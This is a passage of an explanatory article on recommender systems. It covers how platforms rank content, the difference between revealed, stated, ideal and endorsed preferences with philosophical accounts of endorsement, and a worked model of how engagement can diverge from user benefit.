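# Stated preferences and endorsed values in recommender systems, and their effect on how users develop

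## What could a recommender system try to give its user?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large set to show a given user, and puts them in order. Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix's rows of films all come from such systems. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, using the user's past activity and the setting, such as the time of day or the video now playing. A large platform may hold billions of items, far more than anyone can look at. In practice, the platform's engineers decide which few are the right ones to show, largely by choosing what the software should predict and how much each prediction should count.

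Recommender systems usually try to give users what they will engage with, as measured by clicks, likes, shares and watch time. But people also say what they want in surveys and settings, and their answers often differ from what they click on. Many people also want to change their own preferences, so that they care less about one kind of thing and more about another. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have asked whether a recommender could serve these stated preferences and wishes, and how doing so would affect users' tastes.

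### The four stages

Platforms keep most of their code private. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common four-stage design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a penalty at a later stage. Moderation typically removes the same items for every user, while the results of later stages depend on the user.

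Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On a service built around following, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. Other platforms typically choose candidates with a smaller, less compute-intensive version of the model they use in the next stage.

In the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate a score for the value of showing it to that user at that moment, then sorts the candidates by score. Ranking scores each item separately, so the top ten could all concern the same scandal. Re-ranking corrects for this by considering the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same author. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for re-ranking, which is that a feed with little variety may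 hold people's attention in the short term but spoil the platform for them over time.

Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. That version gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and ranks them. It filters out old, already seen or unsafe posts both before and after ranking, then mixes in advertisements. The 2025 version also added Grok, X's own large language model, to moderation, labelling and ranking.

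### How ranking turns predictions into a score

Most of what matters for the user's feed happens in the ranking formula, which some platforms call a value model. Thorburn and colleagues give a simplified example, and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, prints it as follows:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

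Pr(like) is the probability that the user will like the item if she sees it, as estimated by a model trained on past behaviour. Dwell time is how long she will spend looking at it. The last three terms are penalties based on estimates of what kind of item it is, rather than what the user will do with it. The weights are invented for illustration.

Suppose a user named Ruth clicks on celebrity gossip most evenings. She has told the app, through its settings, that she wants running videos. She also wishes she were a patient reader of history, someone who finishes a long book on the Thirty Years' War and looks for another. The system has two candidates for the top of her feed, a short clip about an actor's divorce and a long essay on the war. The probabilities here are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

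| Term | Weight | Gossip clip: prediction | Gossip clip: points | History essay: prediction | History essay: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | +1 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Comment | +3 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Share | +10 | 0.04 | +0.40 | 0.01 | +0.10 |
| Dwell time | +4 | 0.50 | +2.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
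| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 1.49 | | 0.81 |

The gossip clip ranks above the essay, even after much heavier penalties. The essay would take far longer to read than the clip takes to watch, but Ruth has scrolled past such essays before, so the model predicts, perhaps accurately, that she will spend twelve seconds on this one.

The ranking also depends on the weights, which the platform sets. If the platform tripled the clickbait weight to 30, the clip would fall to 0.49 and the essay to 0.61, and their order would reverse without any change in the predictions. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish two steps in X's published formula, predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, and setting its worth, which is a judgement by the platform. In the code that X released in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of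 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. X kept the additive form when it released its recommender again in January 2026, and it reduced the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published that August.

Platforms choose their weights in several ways, according to Thorburn and colleagues. Some favour one behaviour, as YouTube does with watch time. Some use an algorithm to find the weights that do best on a single overriding measure, such as whether users keep coming back. Weights may differ from user to user, and they may need adjusting when the interface changes, since a bigger "like" button attracts more careless likes. Outsiders can seldom check the result. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that is missing from its public release.

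No large platform ranks by engagement alone, as the penalty terms show, and the score also has to reflect the interests of advertisers, creators and the company. For the part of the score that concerns Ruth, a platform could aim at no fewer than four things.

### Four targets

The first target is the user's revealed preferences, which are inferred from what she does. It is the closest to the formula above. Ruth clicks on gossip and stays to the end, so her feed fills with gossip and with whatever else people who behave like her watch. If she sometimes lingers on a running video, a few of those will appear too.

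A platform could instead follow Ruth's stated preferences, which she reports when asked or enters through a control. A stated preference about content, such as a request to see more or less of a topic, is called a stated interest. Ruth might state hers by ticking a topic, pressing "see fewer posts like this" or, on some newer controls, typing a request. Her feed would then open with training advice and race footage, and the divorce clip would move down or disappear.

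These two targets overlap only partly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed with the categories they went on to read. For 77% of them, the category they read most was on their list, compared with 62% when the lists were randomly shuffled. On average, only about 23% of the categories that appeared in either a user's list or their set of most-read categories appeared in both. The lists were therefore informative, but they missed much of what people read.

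A third possibility is to satisfy ideal preferences, which are what a person says she would ideally want, as opposed to what she feels drawn to now. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each, they asked "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?", with answers on a 100-point scale. Both answers are self-reports, so even the "actual" preferences were not measured by clicks. The researchers trained one recommender on each kind of answer, and the two chose different articles. The one trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to recommend the scandal.

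Ruth would presumably give the divorce clip a high "actual" score and a low "ideal" one, and the essay the opposite. A feed built on her ideal preferences would therefore put the essay first, but it is less clear how it would rank the running videos. She asked for them, but a request entered in a settings page does not show whether the user thinks well of what she asked for. Ruth may want the videos only because they are fun after work.

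The fourth target is what Ruth endorses. An endorsed value is one that a person stands behind after reflection and wants to guide her choices. Her endorsed character is the set of tastes, habits and traits she wants, on reflection, to have. Both depend on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, a notion that comes chiefly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Brown uses the term volitional alignment for a match between what a person acts on and what she reflectively endorses, which Ruth lacks on most evenings.

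This target differs from the third, though both put history in front of Ruth. An ideal preference, as Khambatta and colleagues measure it, concerns whether she would ideally read a particular essay, while endorsed character concerns what kind of reader she is. A system could show Ruth a worthy essay every night for a year, and she could dutifully open each one but still prefer to watch the clip. That system would do fairly well by the third standard but fail by the fourth. A feed aimed at her endorsed character might start with a ten-minute story about a single siege and lengthen the pieces as her patience grew. It might also be short, or send her away from the app to read a book, which no system using a formula that rewards dwell time would do.

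For many users the choice of target makes little difference. Someone who watches running videos, asks for them and is glad to be a person who likes them would get much the same feed from all four. The choice matters for people like Ruth, but there is little evidence of what they want apart from their clicks. Ruth has clicked hundreds of times but set her topics only once. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that platforms survey only a very small fraction of their users. The usual survey question is about a post or a video, not about the kind of person the user hopes to become.

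A new target may also have to be applied before the ranking stage. If candidate generation uses a lightweight model of Ruth's clicks, the history essay may never be among the 500 items that the ranking formula scores.

### Where the question came from

Early recommender systems relied mostly on ratings that users gave deliberately. Over time developers moved to behavioural data, which is far more plentiful and predicts future behaviour very well. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) objected that the field had gone too far, because developers trained and judged their systems on behaviour and tended to ignore what users said whenever it conflicted with what they did.

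Ekstrand and Willemsen argued partly from respect for users: every system embodies somebody's values, and users should have a say in whose. They also had a practical argument, citing a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, whose key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish a viewer who benefited from the service from one who was addicted to it. They wrote that a user who says one thing and does another may not understand her own desires, in which case a system does well to ignore her words and follow her clicks. Or she may want to change her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on past clicks reinforce the habit she wants to lose. Ruth's settings and clicks are consistent with either explanation. Ekstrand and Willemsen asked whether recommenders were feeding users' "better or lesser selves", and listed goals for which past behaviour seemed a poor guide, such as eating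 more healthily, changing one's taste in music and cutting down on "hate-reads". They accepted that behavioural data served most existing applications well. Their paper called for research and reported no experiment.

The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues widened the question to values in general, which they defined as whatever people consider important in life. Its 21 authors, including Ekstrand, came from universities, civil society groups and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. They listed values that seemed relevant to recommenders, including usefulness, control, well-being and diversity. They argued that avoiding harm was too narrow a goal, because a recommender must choose something, and that choice requires an account of what is good as well as what is bad. They defined engagement as a set of ordinary user behaviours *thought* to correlate with value to the user, the platform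 or others, which leaves open how strong the correlation is. The open problems they identified included how to design controls that people actually use and how to get feedback that does not come from behaviour.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the standard justification for recommenders, that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them, lacks a coherent normative foundation. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports a test of asking members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to guess how they would rate a particular film. A member's single guess predicted her later rating better than all the machine signals combined, and adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. However, members left most requests for a guess unanswered, which is the standing practical objection to asking. The result supports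 Ekstrand and Willemsen on stated preferences but does not address the harder half of their question, because a person can predict correctly that she will enjoy a film and still wish she had no taste for films of that kind.

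## When does a person endorse a want, and not merely state it?

Someone who enjoys a kind of film but wishes she did not is judging one of her own wants. When such a judgement is favourable, philosophers say that the person endorses the want, but they disagree about what endorsement is. The best-known account treats it as a desire about a desire. Rival accounts base it on a judgement about what is worth doing, on the advice of a better-informed self, or on what a person has decided to pay attention to. The same user's want can count as endorsed on one account and not on another, so anyone building a recommender around endorsement has to know which account they are relying on.

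### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Gary Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982), alongside his own reply. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as watch a clip, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have certain desires. But he thought his account needed more than second-order desires. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but has no wish to act on it by taking the drug. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a certain desire to be the one that actually moves her to act.

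Nobody can have a second-order volition in favour of a desire she lacks, and this matters for Ruth. She may feel some pull towards the essay on the Thirty Years' War and want that pull to beat the attraction of the divorce clip, in which case she has a second-order volition. If history leaves her cold and she only wishes it didn't, she has a second-order desire and no more, and the essay would satisfy nothing she yet wants. (The philosopher Agnes Callard's term for working towards a value one does not yet have is aspiration.)

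Frankfurt's main illustration compares three drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt calls this taking of sides identification. It makes the desire to refrain more truly the addict's own, so he can say that the force driving him to the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires and be clever at obtaining the drug, but he has no preference about which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. A record of what each man does would look the same, just as Ruth's record of clicks on gossip would look the same whether she minded the habit, liked it or had never thought about it.

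Frankfurt required little of a second-order volition. It need not be moral, and his 1971 paper allows that a person may form one capriciously. It need not involve a struggle either, since some people who want to be kind are simply moved by kindness. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) went further and described identification as the default. People accept most of what they find in themselves, sometimes with approval and sometimes "in weary resignation", and either kind of acceptance makes the attitude theirs. A person dissociates herself from a desire only when it is objectionable or alien to her, and she then gives it no place among her priorities. On this view, a person who has a desire faces the problem of whether to accept or disown it, and the desire does not by itself give her a reason to satisfy it.

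In the same lectures, Frankfurt extends the idea to character. He thinks a person takes responsibility for a disposition by identifying with it, whatever its origin. Aristotle, by contrast, held that people are responsible for their character to the extent that their own voluntary acts formed it. On Frankfurt's view, Ruth's taste for history could be fully hers even if a recommender had created it. This is a problem for anyone concerned about manufactured endorsement.

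### The regress, and valuing as an alternative

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should count as the person's own view. It is itself a desire, so bringing it into an inner conflict only adds another competing desire, without giving any of them special standing. A person could also be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to support it, the third needs a fourth, and the series has no natural end.

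Frankfurt anticipated the problem. He wrote in 1971 that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, so no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go to a higher order does not explain why the order where a person stopped has authority.

Frankfurt answered Watson in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He compared the person to someone checking a sum. She could always recalculate, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same result. A commitment is decisive, or wholehearted, when she makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Frankfurt later described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in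 which the person has no active interest in changing how she stands towards her desires. Peeters grants that both replies stop the regress, but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for personhood, which Frankfurt wanted the theory to explain.

The comparison with arithmetic arguably helps Watson as much as Frankfurt. A sum has a right answer, and checking it entitles a person to be confident. If a commitment gets its authority in the same way, that authority comes from her inquiry into what is worth wanting and depends little on the order of the desire. She can also be confident and wrong, since questions can remain after she decides that none do. Other philosophers doubt that wholeheartedness is worth aiming for. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which being in two minds contributes to a person's wellbeing.

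Watson himself proposes separating valuing from desiring. To value something is to think it good or worth doing, and people can desire what they do not value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some good in what she desires but desires it more strongly than she values it, as Ruth presumably does with gossip.

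Whether a person endorses a want depends on where it comes from, since a want based on her values can have the same object as one that is not. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she thinks she ought to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. Watson takes a person's values to be the ends and principles that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good and defensible life. He concedes that it is something of a fiction to suppose that most people already have such a conception worked out. He also holds that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against its being her value. Ruth can show that she values history without finishing the history book, but she does have to feel some inclination to pick it up.

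Watson reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. On his view, people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they prefer, and their preferences about their desires follow from the answer. Ruth thinks the Thirty Years' War is worth understanding, so she wishes she were keener to read about it. Frankfurt and Watson would also disagree about Ruth if she gave up on history and simply accepted her gossip habit. On Frankfurt's later account, she identifies with the habit because she has consented to it, but on Watson's, she may still think it a poor use of her evenings.

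### What a better-informed self would want

A person who considers a desire calmly may still be badly informed. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. The informed Lonnie may want quite different things for himself, so Railton defines the actual Lonnie's good by what the informed Lonnie would want for a man in the actual Lonnie's position.

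Some economists use the related idea of latent preferences, which are the preferences a person would act on if she were perfectly rational. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, cites Railton as a philosophical example of this approach and lists several difficulties. Nobody can observe the choices of a perfectly rational self, so it is unclear how anyone could find out what they would be. That self's interests might also be so different that satisfying its preferences would leave the actual person indifferent or even upset. And a rational person may prefer to suffer some harm in another's place, even though satisfying that preference does not make her better off.

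Railton partly answers the worry about different interests, because his informed self is advising the actual one. But a person doesn't endorse advice just because her informed self would give it. A perfectly informed Ruth might conclude that the actual Ruth will never take to military history and would do better with gossip and an early night. That could well be true, and good for her to know, but if Ruth heard the advice and rejected it, it would be odd to say that she had endorsed it all along. Ideal-advisor theories work better as accounts of what is good for a person than of what she endorses, and a platform that relied on one would be acting on its own guess about what a perfectly informed Ruth would say.

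### Values as policies of attention

The accounts so far compare things a person might do, get or want. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, starts earlier, with how a person finds the options to choose from. For example, a man who makes a witty remark to his colleagues has that remark to choose because he was already looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls this an attentional policy, a practice of looking for a certain kind of thing in a certain kind of setting. He thinks these policies reveal more about a person than the final choice does.

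Only some attentional policies are values. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely. Both adopted their policies to get a result. Someone who becomes more honest with her friends may also notice results, such as unexpected help, but she may take them as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. Edelman calls this kind of conclusion a constitutive judgement, and he defines values as the attentional policies that people adopt because of such judgements.

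He suggests interview questions for telling values from means. The interviewer asks why the policy is wise. If the reasons all point to one result, the policy is probably a means. Scattered reasons, and a sense of having only begun to discover the benefits, suggest a value. The interviewer can also ask whether the person would be glad to have a clone do it for her. If Ruth wants to read about the Thirty Years' War so that she can hold her own at dinner with her brother-in-law, she would happily let the clone do the reading, or settle for a summary. If she reads history to work out how people made decisions without knowing how things would end, she would want to do the reading herself.

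This makes Edelman's account an alternative to ranking outcomes. A ranking shows that Ruth puts the essay above the clip, while a policy of attention describes what she is looking for. If she follows the actor's divorce because she is curious how people behave when a marriage ends, the gossip may serve one of her values, and an essay that is mostly troop numbers may not.

Edelman applies the same thinking to individual choices. In his example, Janet takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com, explaining that her children have to eat and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman judges whether the choice expresses that value by how she searched. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have come across a wide variety of options, but if she had been desperate for any wage, she would have considered a narrow range of jobs. He proposes that recommenders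 count only "meaningful choices", those guided by a person's values.

Edelman admits that this information takes more introspection and eloquence to provide than a click does, and is much harder to verify. He does not claim that his interviews could run at the scale a recommender needs. He also writes that his tests for a value almost always agree with one another, but his draft paper gives no data to support this.

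### Stating without endorsing, and endorsing without stating

Under all of these accounts, a person can state a want without endorsing it. Suppose that Ruth, who asked for running videos, also ticked three other topics in her settings. She ticked baking on a whim that lasted a weekend, history because she wants to be drawn to it, and opera because a colleague was looking over her shoulder. The platform receives the same signal each time, but only the tick for history expresses a second-order desire.

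People can also mislead themselves about what they value. Watson discusses wants that come purely from upbringing. A man raised to believe that divorce is always wicked may still shrink from it, and feel guilty at the thought, when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values because people express them in the language of right and wrong. Ruth might likewise have been raised to believe that serious people read history. If she feels guilty about not reading it, but on calm reflection cannot see what would be good about doing so, she does not value it in Watson's sense, even if she ticked the box sincerely.

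A person may also endorse a value she has never put into words, just as Frankfurt's kind people can want to be kind without announcing it. Ruth may stop to read every notice about the street where she grew up, and she would defend the habit if challenged, but nobody has challenged it and the settings page has no option for it.

Asking people what they want can also change their answer. Brown cites psychological research on preferences that people form only when asked about them. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She starts to feel frustrated with it when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and she comes to endorse her desire to be a painter only by thinking about that question. A survey that asks users what they want to care about could have the same effect, so their answers might partly result from the survey itself.

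### An item, a desire and a character

Ruth may endorse an item, a desire or a character, and endorsing one of them does not commit her to the others.

A person endorses an item when she judges that it is worth her time at that moment. In the week her home loan comes up for renewal, Ruth may think a guide to mortgage rates is worth reading. But she doesn't want to be interested in mortgages and would be glad never to think about them again. A system that treated her approval of the guide as a sign of what she wants to care about would fill her feed with home finance.

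When Ruth endorses a desire, she wants it to move her to act. For example, she may want to act on her interest in history rather than her interest in gossip, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. She can have that volition and still find a particular history essay dull or badly argued. She can also endorse her curiosity about other people's lives but dislike a clip about a divorce because it is cruel.

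Endorsing a character settles very little about what to watch on any one evening, since a patient reader of history can watch a gossip clip on a Friday without conflict. The platform also cannot work out the character Ruth wants to have by adding up the items she approves. She might judge each of forty short clips harmless and still not want to be someone who watches forty clips in a night. She objects to the pattern, which does not appear in her judgement of any single clip.

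### Brown's volitional alignment

Brown applies Frankfurt's theory to recommender systems. He treats authenticity, or being one's real self, as having several dimensions, including self-understanding and volitional alignment, which is the match between what a person acts on and what she endorses. The reluctant lawyer lacks volitional alignment because she wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day but does not endorse that desire. Brown concludes that to live authentically she would have to quit and try her best at painting. He accepts that, on this view, giving in to a bad habit, even systematically, is a way of not being oneself, because who a person really is depends on her second-order desires, including those she never acts on.

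Brown argues that current recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that reveals little about second-order desires. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may have liked it and want more, hated it, been drawn in while thinking it a waste of time, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. Brown adds that such a pause is barely a decision, so it is strange to treat it as evidence of what a person wants. He also cites a 2022 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song on limits to smartphone use, in which 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks without being paid to. People who restrict their own future behaviour apparently do not endorse all of it.

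The evidence that many people are out of alignment seems fairly good. The theory has two weaknesses as a design target. Brown describes second-order desires as the ones we reflectively endorse, but Frankfurt allowed them to be capricious, so Watson's question arises again. The lawyer's wish to paint might be a romantic notion that she has examined no more closely than her parents' wishes. Brown partly answers this by suggesting that second-order desires should fit what would make the particular person flourish. He writes that it would be strange to try to become someone suited to pursuits one naturally avoids. But this fit is a further standard beyond alignment, and Ruth's plan to become a reader of long history books might not meet it.

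The other weakness is that a person's actions and endorsements can be brought into line by changing either one. Frankfurt's willing addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. Ruth's behaviour would match her wishes if she read more history, but also if she stopped minding that she doesn't. A recommender that aimed only for this match could succeed by weakening her wish to read history.

### Should endorsement outrank enjoyment?

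Ruth enjoys the gossip, so why should her wish to be a different sort of reader count for more than her pleasure? The case for favoring endorsement is clearest when a person sees no value in a desire, as with the squash player. Few people feel that way about gossip. Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so in his own view he loses nothing. The other sees real good in sex but thinks a celibate life will be more fulfilling, so he knows he is giving something up. Ruth is probably more like the second man. She values history more than gossip, but she still sees some worth in gossip and would lose something if her feed removed it all.

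Some objections to recommending what people enjoy are really objections to recommending what they click on. Fanciullo distinguishes genuine desires, which involve being attracted to something or excited by it, from merely behavioural ones, which are only dispositions to go and get it. People who loathe the dentist but go anyway have only a behavioural desire to go. He divides preferences in the same way, and argues that behavioural preferences are linked to choice and genuine preferences to welfare. If that is right, a twelve-second pause over a flashy video is weak evidence that the video did the viewer any good, whatever she endorses. But the distinction also weakens the case for recommending worthy essays. If Ruth reads about the Thirty Years' War without any genuine desire to, she is acting on her values but may get little out of it, at least for now.

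Enjoyment is also often part of what people endorse. Watson points out that most of us would regret it if hunger disappeared and tasteless capsules nourished us, because we value having appetites as well as satisfying them. A person with a puritan upbringing may decide, after calm reflection, that pleasure is worth pursuing and that she would like to lose her inhibitions. A designer who assumed that people endorse only their serious preferences would misjudge what she values.

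What a person endorses therefore seems to deserve priority over what merely catches her attention. It also deserves priority over what she really enjoys, if she has considered the pleasure she would lose and still thinks something else is better. The case for giving it priority is much weaker when she endorses it mostly out of guilt, or when she has never tried the life she says she wants. From what we know about Ruth, she has good reasons to want more history in her feed, but she has not said that she wants the gossip removed.

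## What can behaviour and survey answers each reveal about what a person wants?

Ruth's platform can try to find out what she wants by studying her clicks or by asking her. Economists were arguing about how to infer preferences from behaviour long before feeds existed. Paul Samuelson's revealed preference theory, from the 1930s and 1940s, starts from what people choose, whereas earlier theories explained choices by preferences, such as a preference for whatever gives more pleasure. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in Samuelson's theory a preference ordering is just a formal way of representing choices, with no reference to motive. In this theory, if Ruth opens the divorce clip when she could have opened the essay, she prefers the clip by definition.

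### What a choice leaves open

In 1977, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that economists were using one preference ordering for too many purposes. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that the ordering has to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarize his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. These can differ. Suppose Ruth watches all eleven minutes of her nephew's school concert because she thinks an aunt should. She gets little out of it and doesn't want the platform to recommend more school concerts, but a viewing log would show only that she watched the video.

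Brown illustrates Sen's point with a smoker. Someone who sees the smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward he feels he has earned or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that observers need other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If so, even a long record of choices can't settle what someone wants on its own. A dinner guest might take an apple when the bowl holds two, but take nothing when it holds one. She seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple, until we learn that she thinks it rude to take the last one. Ruth may likewise open gossip clips at home and scroll past them on the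 train, where other people can see her screen.

Different motives for the same behaviour call for different recommendations in a feed. In Brown's example of the twelve-second pause, he skips one video and then stops at another, and his possible explanations for stopping call for incompatible recommendations.

| What happened during the twelve seconds | What he would want next |
|---|---|
| He enjoys videos like y | More like y |
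| y caught his eye, and he has no preference between the two kinds | Either kind |
| y caught his eye, but he thinks such videos waste his time | More like x |
| y caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds waste his time | Something else |
| He stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking | The pause gives no guidance |
| He hate-watched y | No more like y |

More data would rule out some of these explanations. His spouse will not start talking every time a video of that kind appears, so the interruptions should average out over hundreds of pauses. Enjoyment and hate-watching are harder to separate because he would stop again in either case, so a platform could forecast his pauses perfectly without being able to tell which one caused them.

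The errors are probably also biased in one direction. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from one user to the next. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly from them. Lerman bases this on existing research and reports no new experiment. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that standard testing may hide the problem. Developers commonly score a recommender by whether it picks the items that users in an old log found for themselves. If it offered Ruth something better than what she clicked on that evening, the test would count that as a mistake.

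### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled mathematically what can go wrong when a platform takes long sessions as a sign of satisfied users. They assumed the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

The user in their model has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". Each item she watches may or may not appeal to her impulsive side. If it does, she goes on to the next item automatically, even if on reflection she would rather leave. If it doesn't, she decides reflectively whether to stay. She also decides reflectively whether to open the app in the first place, and in doing so she takes into account how her impulses are likely to behave. The model has four parameters:

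- The value, v̄, is the average benefit of an item to her reflective side, for as long as she is still getting something out of the session.
- The outside option, W, is the benefit she would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- The span, q, is the probability after each item that she still has a use for another. Once she has no further use for them, later items give her nothing.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue. (Moreish is a British word for food, such as potato chips, that is hard to stop eating.)

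A session then has two phases. In the first, Ruth gets something from what she watches. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second, she has had enough but her impulses keep her watching, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. Each of these costs her W, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

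Expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, Ruth doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she has a use for ten clips on average. The table shows what happens as the clips become more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips she has a use for | Further clips | Total watched | Benefit to Ruth |
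|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fifth, her time on the platform nearly triples and her benefit almost disappears. At 0.96, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away. The platform's engineers, who see only the total, would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes time on the platform leaves the user with zero benefit. In this example, that happens at about 0.952, where she watches 30 clips.

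A long session can also be a good sign. If the clips had no moreishness but a span of about 0.947, Ruth would again watch 19 on average, but her benefit would be 38 instead of 11. Engineers who tested both changes and judged them only by average session length would have no reason to prefer either.

Users can also spend more time for less benefit when impulse plays no part. If the clips have a moreishness of zero, a span of 0.95 and a value of 1.5, Ruth watches 20 of them for a benefit of 10, when ten better clips would have given her a benefit of 20. A drawn-out series of instructional videos has this effect when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximizes time is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value.

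Moreishness is not bad in itself. Suppose the more moreish clips are also better, so that v̄ is 3 + p. Ruth's benefit then rises from 20 to a peak of about 24.7, at a moreishness of 0.68, before falling. If no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing time does almost as well for her as maximizing benefit. Engagement could therefore be a reasonable guide to benefit for one kind of content and a bad one for another on the same platform.

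The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that items are independent and that the user can accurately estimate how much a visit will benefit her. It also counts only the benefit to her reflective side. If Ruth enjoys the nine further clips, her pleasure adds nothing to the total, because Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. They needed some such choice to get a result, but this one assumes that reflection outranks enjoyment, which is disputed. Reflective preferences in this sense also do not amount to endorsed values, since Ruth might want to stop after ten clips simply because she is tired.

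A few survey answers could help a lot in identifying the problem. If Ruth says she wanted ten clips and the log shows 19, the nine she didn't want imply a moreishness of 0.9. Because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out what kind of content a platform has, then deciding how far to trust engagement. They warn against just minimizing regretted time, since someone who never opens the app has no regretted time. The method depends on Ruth accurately reporting how many clips she wanted.

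### What goes wrong with answers

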